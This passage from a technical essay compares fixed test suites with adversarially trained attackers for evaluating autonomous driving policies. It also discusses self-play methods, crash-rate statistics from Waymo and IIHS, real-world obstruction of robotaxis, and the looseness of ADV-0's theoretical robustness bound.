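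Even the wider grid leaves out manoeuvres that a trained attacker might find. With the harder variation, the dummy brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which is also the limit for the front cars in the highway study. But the dummy holds a steady speed and then brakes once, whereas one of Kuutti and colleagues' 2020 lead cars began by repeatedly speeding up and slowing down.

### Comparing the two measures

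| | Fixed suite | Fresh adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | High in simulation, because the same scenes can run again | Lower, because another training run may find a different attack |
| Comparability | Every policy meets the same situations | Each policy meets a different attacker, so the result also depends on the search |
| Known hazards | The tester can include each one | The attacker may ignore a hazard if it finds an easier exploit |
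| Cost | One run per scene | Many training runs per policy, followed by test episodes |
| Training to the test | Easy once the scenes or scoring rules are public | Harder, though a developer can prepare for the attack method and its limits |

Repeating a physical test takes more care. Euro NCAP allows 2 kilometres per hour of tolerance in impact speed when it checks a prediction. If a car still falls short in a test without an added variation, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car has to pass both.

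Training new adversaries takes much more computation than running a fixed suite, but the difference is shrinking. Each version of Val14 takes 1,118 runs, while training the new front cars in the highway study took 12,500 episodes for each follower. PufferDrive, the simulator that BehaviorBench uses, runs about 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan, which makes training adversaries much more practical.

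Developers can train a policy for a suite's scoring rules. *CaRL* changed its policy's reward to match nuPlan's weights and doubled the training to a billion samples. The policy's Val14 score rose by 2.6 points with replayed traffic and 2.5 with reactive traffic. Some of that gain may come from the extra training, but a policy can score higher on a test without becoming safer in situations the test leaves out.

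Near-perfect suite scores also don't show whether a hostile car could exploit the policy. The co-trained highway follower, for example, was safe in ordinary driving but easy to attack.

A newly trained adversary doesn't test whether the policy drives well when nobody attacks, or whether it makes progress. The follower that stayed 585 metres behind the car ahead withstood every attack, but BehaviorBench would give zero to a car that missed its goal because it fell so far behind. If a system cuts the car's speed by more than 35 kilometres per hour, Euro NCAP requires the manufacturer to provide evidence that it rarely brakes for no reason.

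Attackers also can't reveal hazards outside their admissible set. For example, an attacker that controls only the speed of the car in front can't reproduce a Euro NCAP night test in which a child runs out from behind an obstruction.

### Did anyone attack UncArms or CounterPlay?

The main results for two self-play methods from autumn 2026 come from fixed suites. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes UncArms, in which one network controls all the cars. In each training episode, half of the cars try to reach their goals safely. The others get an extra reward for making their three nearest neighbours more uncertain. The software measures uncertainty by running the network five times with different parts randomly switched off and comparing the outputs. The cars with the extra reward therefore put pressure on the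 rest, but they get nothing for causing a crash.

On Val14, UncArms reached its goal without a collision in 99.12 per cent of runs, compared with 97.97 per cent for ordinary self-play. The other vehicles replayed their recorded paths. These percentages can't be compared with PDM's 92.1, which is an official nuPlan score. The paper also reports a collision rate of 9.53 per cent for UncArms in the same test. If both figures counted the same runs and collisions, the success rate could be no higher than 90.47 per cent, so the counts must differ in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

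Most of the improvement came from reaching the goal more often (99.24 per cent compared with 98.27). The collision rates were almost equal, at 9.53 and 9.61 per cent. On a larger test of 10,000 Waymo scenes, UncArms had the higher collision rate, 2.25 per cent compared with 1.92.

Marvi and colleagues did not train an attacker against the finished policy. In the Waymo test, every car used the same policy in its normal role, so none was trying to cause trouble. Training a new attacker would probably be practical, since UncArms trained at about 46,000 steps per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, the 20 million steps that Gleave and colleagues used for each attack would take about seven minutes. A driving attacker might need far more steps, but there would be time for many attempts.

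*CounterPlay* starts with a policy already trained for 100 billion steps of self-play. When the policy fails, the software returns to an earlier moment and tries again in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a successful retry only if no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road when it originally didn't, or sooner than it originally did, and the retry works again with different random choices. The policy then learns to drive that way in its normal style.

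CounterPlay and continued self-play each ran for a billion extra steps. Averaged over BehaviorBench's eight kinds of traffic, CounterPlay scored 66.6 in the interactive scenes and 75.9 in the random ones, while continued self-play scored 58.7 and 68.2.

These gains came mainly from cars no longer waiting too long. In the interactive scenes, the original policy ran out of time in 23.1 per cent of runs. CounterPlay completed 45.9 per cent of those runs and continued self-play completed 4.9 per cent, so CounterPlay had about 9.5 more successes per hundred runs overall. CounterPlay's at-fault collision rate was slightly higher, at 2.57 per cent compared with 2.17. With more aggressive settings, its rate was lower than that of continued self-play, so the method doesn't always trade safety for progress.

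CounterPlay wasn't tested against a newly trained attacker either. All eight kinds of traffic were frozen, and four came from the network that CounterPlay started from. Encouragingly, the gains were larger in less familiar traffic, reaching 10 points with replayed recordings. But a driver that hesitates less could be easier or harder for a hostile car to exploit, and neither benchmark score shows which.

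### A test that adapts to each planner

*Evaluation as Evolution* generates new traffic for each planner it tests. The software first lets the planner drive through a scene and identifies the vehicles most involved in close encounters. A language model then removes candidates that couldn't plausibly interfere, such as parked cars that block nothing. Finally, a traffic model generates new movements, pushing the chosen vehicles towards a collision while limiting unrealistic behaviour in all vehicles.

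The researchers tested three planners against attacks of the same strength: a rule-based planner that follows lanes, another that uses IDM, and BITS, which is partly learned.

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Front | Side | Rear | Relative impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-following | 51.4% | 11.4% | 42.9% | 28.6% | 2.1 m/s |
| IDM | 51.4% | 25.7% | 24.7% | 25.7% | 2.2 m/s |
| BITS | 25.7% | 17.1% | 20.0% | 17.1% | 19.7 m/s |

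The lane-following planner and IDM failed equally often, but the lane-following planner was mostly hit from the side, while IDM's collisions were spread evenly. A fixed suite of mostly cut-ins might have ranked IDM well ahead. BITS crashed half as often as the others, but at about nine times the relative speed, so a collision count alone would make it look too safe.

The difference in collision rates may be based on only 35 runs per planner, because the three overall rates equal 18, 18 and 9 out of 35, although any multiple of 35 would also fit. The traffic model stays frozen, so the method is closer to the fixed generators in cross-evaluation than to an attacker that trains against each planner.

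### Storing attacks as regression tests

A regression test checks that a repaired fault hasn't returned. After a successful attack, a tester can save the starting scene, the attacker, the random seed and the simulator version, then run the attack again after every update to the policy. The test is repeatable and takes little compute, and it would show whether the policy had lost an old defence.

A stored attack can stop working even though the policy hasn't improved. Suppose a tested car is 60 metres from the crossing point at a junction, travelling at 15 metres per second. A hostile car, also travelling at 15 metres per second, reaches that point after 4 seconds, and the two collide because the tested car doesn't brake for crossing traffic. After retraining, the tested car drives at 13.5 metres per second and arrives 0.44 seconds later. By then, the hostile car has moved on by 6.7 metres,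 just enough for a car of ordinary length to clear the way. The policy passes the test although it still doesn't brake for crossing traffic.

Saving the attacker's network instead of its path lets the attacker react to the driving policy. But its tactics still fit the old policy, so it may become less effective after the policy is retrained, as Gleave and colleagues' first adversary did.

*Evaluation as Evolution* reports a similar result for a lane-following planner. After fine-tuning on generated attacks, the planner's failure rate at the lower attack strength fell to zero in the scenes used for tuning. In other scenes, it fell by only 30 to 37.5 per cent across the two strengths tested. A tester who used only the tuning scenes at the lower strength would have concluded that the problem was solved.

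Stored attacks also test other policies unevenly. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOcc*, reuse one learned adversary for every planner in their benchmark. One planner's score fell from 0.244 in recorded traffic to 0.065 against this adversary. Another planner, which only drives straight ahead, fell from 0.227 to 0.221. A planner that ignores traffic can hardly be robust, so the adversary was probably a poor match for it, or the run ended too early for the adversary to do much. In recorded traffic, this planner completed only about a quarter of its route on average.

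The way a tester collects attacks can bias the comparison too. If a suite contains only attacks that made policy A crash, A will fail every test. Policy B may fail only 40 per cent of them and still be no safer than A, because nobody searched for B's weaknesses. A fairer suite would include attacks found with equal effort against several policies.

Varying a stored attack slightly makes it harder for a driving policy to pass by luck. A tester can change the hostile car's timing and speed, much as Euro NCAP varies its braking test, and keep some variants secret from the developer. After each retraining, the tester can also search for new attackers, starting some searches from the saved attackers and others from random parameters.

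## How does exploitability relate to crash rates?

A crash rate is an average over the traffic a car happens to meet, while exploitability depends on the most harmful behaviour that the test allows. Let f(ψ) be how many times per mile a car meets traffic behaviour ψ, and c(π, ψ) the probability that driving policy π then crashes. The crash rate R and the worst case W are

$$R(\pi)=\sum_{\psi}f(\psi)\,c(\pi,\psi),\qquad W(\pi)=\max_{\psi\in\Psi}c(\pi,\psi).$$

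If crashes are the only outcome scored and some policy could avoid them all, W is the policy's exploitability. The frequencies f affect R but not W, so R and W can rank policies in opposite orders.

### Two policies that change places

In this invented example, policy A has a rare but severe weakness and policy B often has minor crashes.

| What the car in front does | Encounters per million miles | Policy A crashes in | Policy B crashes in |
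|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard once | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Repeatedly speeds up and slows down, then brakes hard | 0.1 | 90% | 5% |

Policy A has 0.19 crashes per million miles, 0.1 from the first behaviour and 0.09 from the second. Policy B has about 2.0, about ten times as many. But an attacker who can choose either behaviour can make A crash 90 per cent of the time and B only 5 per cent.

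Severity can reverse the order again. Suppose the first behaviour leads to scrapes and the second to high-speed crashes that do 50 times as much harm. Per million miles, A then does as much harm as 4.6 scrapes, and B as much as 2.25.

Each measure limits the other, but only loosely. If the admissible set includes everything that happens in traffic, R can't exceed W times the total number of encounters per mile. For policy B, this limit is 50 crashes per million miles, 25 times the true rate. A limit calculated from a trained attacker's result may also be too low, because the attacker may not find the worst case. Conversely, c(π, ψ) can't exceed R/f(ψ). A low crash rate therefore rules out serious weaknesses to common behaviour, but the policy could still crash every time it meets something very rare.

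### How many miles without a crash?

If a car crashes with probability r in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without a crash is

$$(1-r)^n\approx e^{-rn}.$$

If a policy crashes at an average rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a crash falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. After n miles without a crash, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/n.

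*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to road deaths. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles and record about 96 deaths.

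A short collision-free record is weak evidence of a low crash rate. In Kuutti and colleagues' 2020 study, each car-following policy drove for ten simulated hours without a collision, which is about 670 miles at 30 metres per second. That only shows that the crash rate is below about 4,500 per million miles, whereas American drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles in the cities where driverless taxis operate.

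A very unsafe system is much easier to assess. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate.

These calculations also assume that nothing important changes. Lorenzo Strigini points out that Kalra and Paddock's argument requires both the system and the way people use it to stay the same, in a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). But developers update their software, and other road users learn how the cars behave.

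### What has happened on real roads?

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an independent study of the taxis covering July 2021 to December 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, they had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. The study compared them with human drivers, who drove about 222 billion miles in the same places and period. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the two crash rates.

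Waymo publishes its own comparison of crash rates for its taxis and human drivers, which runs to June 2026 and covers 271.3 million miles. For the human drivers, it uses police records from the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
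|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–76% |
| Crash with any injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals allow only for chance in the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human rates as exact. The first row covers 64 crashes, and the other two cover about 183 and 3, estimated from Waymo's percentages. The last row could also miss some crashes, because Waymo classifies a case as unknown if it can't get the police report in time.

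The comparison may be more uncertain than these intervals suggest. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the IIHS study found an advantage for Waymo of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Waymo's figures for injury crashes, the advantage was larger in San Francisco (90 per cent) than in Phoenix (71 per cent). The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting raises the human crash rate if its taxis spend more time in the riskier parts of a city. In Austin, IIHS found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo, but the sample was small.

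Crash rates also depend on what is counted. Human drivers don't report every crash, so Waymo adjusts the human rate for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing a taxi fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with the national number of crashes per mile would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

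Even so, the reduction in injuries is too large to be due to chance, and it is direct evidence about harm in actual traffic, which no attack in simulation can provide. The injury rate also limits how often ordinary traffic can have triggered a hidden weakness. The upper limit on that rate is about 0.78 injury crashes per million miles, so a weakness that always led to an injury can't have come up more often than that.

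Deaths are harder to assess, and Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare them separately. Its total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. The total also combines miles from many software versions, so the average rate may not describe the latest one.

### When people learn how the car reacts

An exploit can become more common once people know about it. In the invented example, policy A's crash rate would match B's, without any change to either policy, if the unusual braking sequence rose from 0.1 to about 2.2 encounters per million miles.

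People already obstruct driverless cars on purpose. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who has been stopping Waymo taxis by pulling in front of them in his car, trapping them with traffic cones, and throwing eggs at them. The cones work because the software treats them as marking areas it must not enter. The district attorney's office said it wasn't pressing charges because there had been no damage, but it was still collecting evidence. Waymo put its total costs at about $2,000.

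According to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, the police attribute about 30 incidents to one man since Waymo's service in Denver opened in September. Waymo's whole fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. If the incidents took place over 12 weeks, he caused at least 0.6 per million miles fleet-wide. The rate in Denver alone must have been far higher.

Obstruction can also put passengers at risk. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that a passenger in San Francisco was helpless and in grave danger while people vandalised the taxi.

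Stopping a car without touching it adds nothing to the crash rate. Waymo's comparison includes crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped taxi, but it leaves out crashes without contact. An adversary trained to lower a return that rewards progress could learn the cone tactic if the simulator let it place cones. An adversary that controlled only other cars could learn the first half of the tactic, which is pulling in front and stopping.

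Stopping for obstacles helps keep a careful car's crash rate low, so developers can't simply remove this response, even though anyone who knows about it can exploit it. The same applies to yielding, since a driver who expects a taxi to brake can cut in front of it with less risk.

These cases are evidence that people find and reuse driverless cars' predictable reactions, but not that people make the cars crash by driving in the unusual ways that trained attackers have found.

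### Does ADV-0's theorem connect the two measures?

If an adversary were the exact best response and real traffic stayed within the admissible set, the policy's average return in traffic could not be lower than its return against that adversary. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, which introduced ADV-0, gives a lower bound that doesn't require an exact best response:

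$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\ge\;J_{\psi}(\pi)-\frac{\gamma V_{\max}\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}.$$

J<sub>real</sub> is the policy's expected return in real traffic, and J<sub>ψ</sub> is its expected return when the adversarial generator supplies the other vehicle's path. V<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible magnitude of a return. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adversarial generator and the original traffic model. It measures how much their probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The last term is a penalty for that difference.

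#### The size of the penalty

The experiments used a discount factor γ of 0.99. If V<sub>max</sub> is 50 and D is 0.01, the penalty is

$$\frac{0.99\times50\times\sqrt2}{0.01}\times\sqrt{0.01}\approx700.$$

Policies trained with ADV-0 had a return of about 45 against its attacks, so the theorem guarantees a return of at least −655 in real traffic. With V<sub>max</sub> at 50, no return can be below −50 anyway, so this bound adds no information. It would be higher than −50 only if D were below about 0.0002.

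Even a V<sub>max</sub> of 50 is low. The paper defines V<sub>max</sub> as the largest reward in one step divided by 1 − γ. If that reward is the 10 points for finishing a route, V<sub>max</sub> is 1,000 and the penalty is about 14,000.

A companion theorem on safety costs has the same problem. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, but with the same γ and D the theorem adds 1,400 to the cost measured under attack.

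#### Checking the proof

The constants follow from the steps of the proof, but the proof is wasteful. It allows for the full difference between the two generators at every time step and then adds up the discounted steps, which multiplies the penalty by roughly 1/(1 − γ), or 100. ADV-0 actually chooses the hostile vehicle's whole path once per episode. Comparing the two distributions of whole paths directly gives a much smaller penalty:

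$$V_{\max}\sqrt{2D}=50\times\sqrt{0.02}\approx7.1.$$

With this penalty, a return of 45 under attack would guarantee about 38 under the original traffic model. The theorem therefore fails at this scale mostly because of how the proof adds up errors.

Even a tighter proof relies on an assumption about real traffic. The theorem is stated for real traffic, but the proof uses the original traffic model instead, on the grounds that a model trained on many recordings is a close approximation. Without this assumption, the bound needs a second penalty for the difference between the model and real traffic. In the tighter version, this penalty is 100ε, where ε is the largest difference between the probability of any set of paths under the model and its probability in real traffic. If ε is 0.05, the guarantee loses another 5 points. Nobody can measure ε by running more attacks in the simulator.

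The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is strong and limit the guarantee to events that the traffic model can plausibly produce. The guarantee probably doesn't cover a man who traps taxis with cones.

Even a tight bound on average return would reveal little about rare crashes. If a crash lowers an episode's return by 50 points and happens once in ten million episodes, it reduces the average return by 0.000005 points. A guarantee with a margin of 7 points is too coarse to show a difference that small.

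### Turning an exploit into a risk estimate

To estimate the risk from an exploit, a tester needs the probability that traffic will produce the behaviour that triggers it. One recorded attack path is too specific, because no real driver will repeat it exactly. The tester first has to vary the attacker's timing, speed and position to find the whole set of behaviours, B, that trigger the same weakness. The exploit then adds

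$$R_B=f(B)\,c(\pi,B)$$

crashes per mile, where f(B) is how often traffic produces something in B and c(π, B) is the average crash probability when it does. Multiplying by the average harm per crash gives the expected harm per mile.

Simulation can estimate c(π, B), but estimating f(B) requires observations of traffic. If B never appears in 10 million miles of recordings, its frequency could still be as high as 0.3 per million miles, by the rule of three (3/n). If the policy crashes in 90 per cent of such encounters, the exploit could cause up to 0.27 crashes per million miles, more than policy A's total of 0.19.

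A traffic model can fill gaps in the recordings. The tester can simulate dangerous behaviours more often than they really occur and then correct for this, a technique called importance sampling:

$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\psi\sim g}\!\left[\frac{f(\psi)}{g(\psi)}\,c(\pi,\psi)\right].$$

Here g(ψ) is the probability of simulating behaviour ψ, and it must be above zero for every behaviour that could cause a crash. Any error in f carries over to the estimated risk, so if the traffic model makes every trigger look ten times too common, the estimate will be ten times too high. Such errors are likely because the model has the fewest examples of rare behaviour. Without the weights f(ψ)/g(ψ), results from dangerous scenes don't give a crash rate, even when the scenes are real, like the 500 recorded ones that ADV-0 also used to test its policies.

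The frequency of cut-ins also depends on the tested car. A car that leaves long gaps experiences more cut-ins than the human drivers in the recordings did.

The past frequency of deliberate attacks is a poor guide to their future frequency, which may rise as soon as the exploit becomes known. A tester can instead calculate how often the trigger would have to occur to double the crash rate, by dividing the current rate by c(π, B). For example, if a fleet had Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and a hypothetical exploit caused an injury crash in 90 per cent of attempts, about 0.74 attempts per million miles would double the rate. The man in Denver stopped taxis nearly that often, averaged over Waymo's whole fleet.
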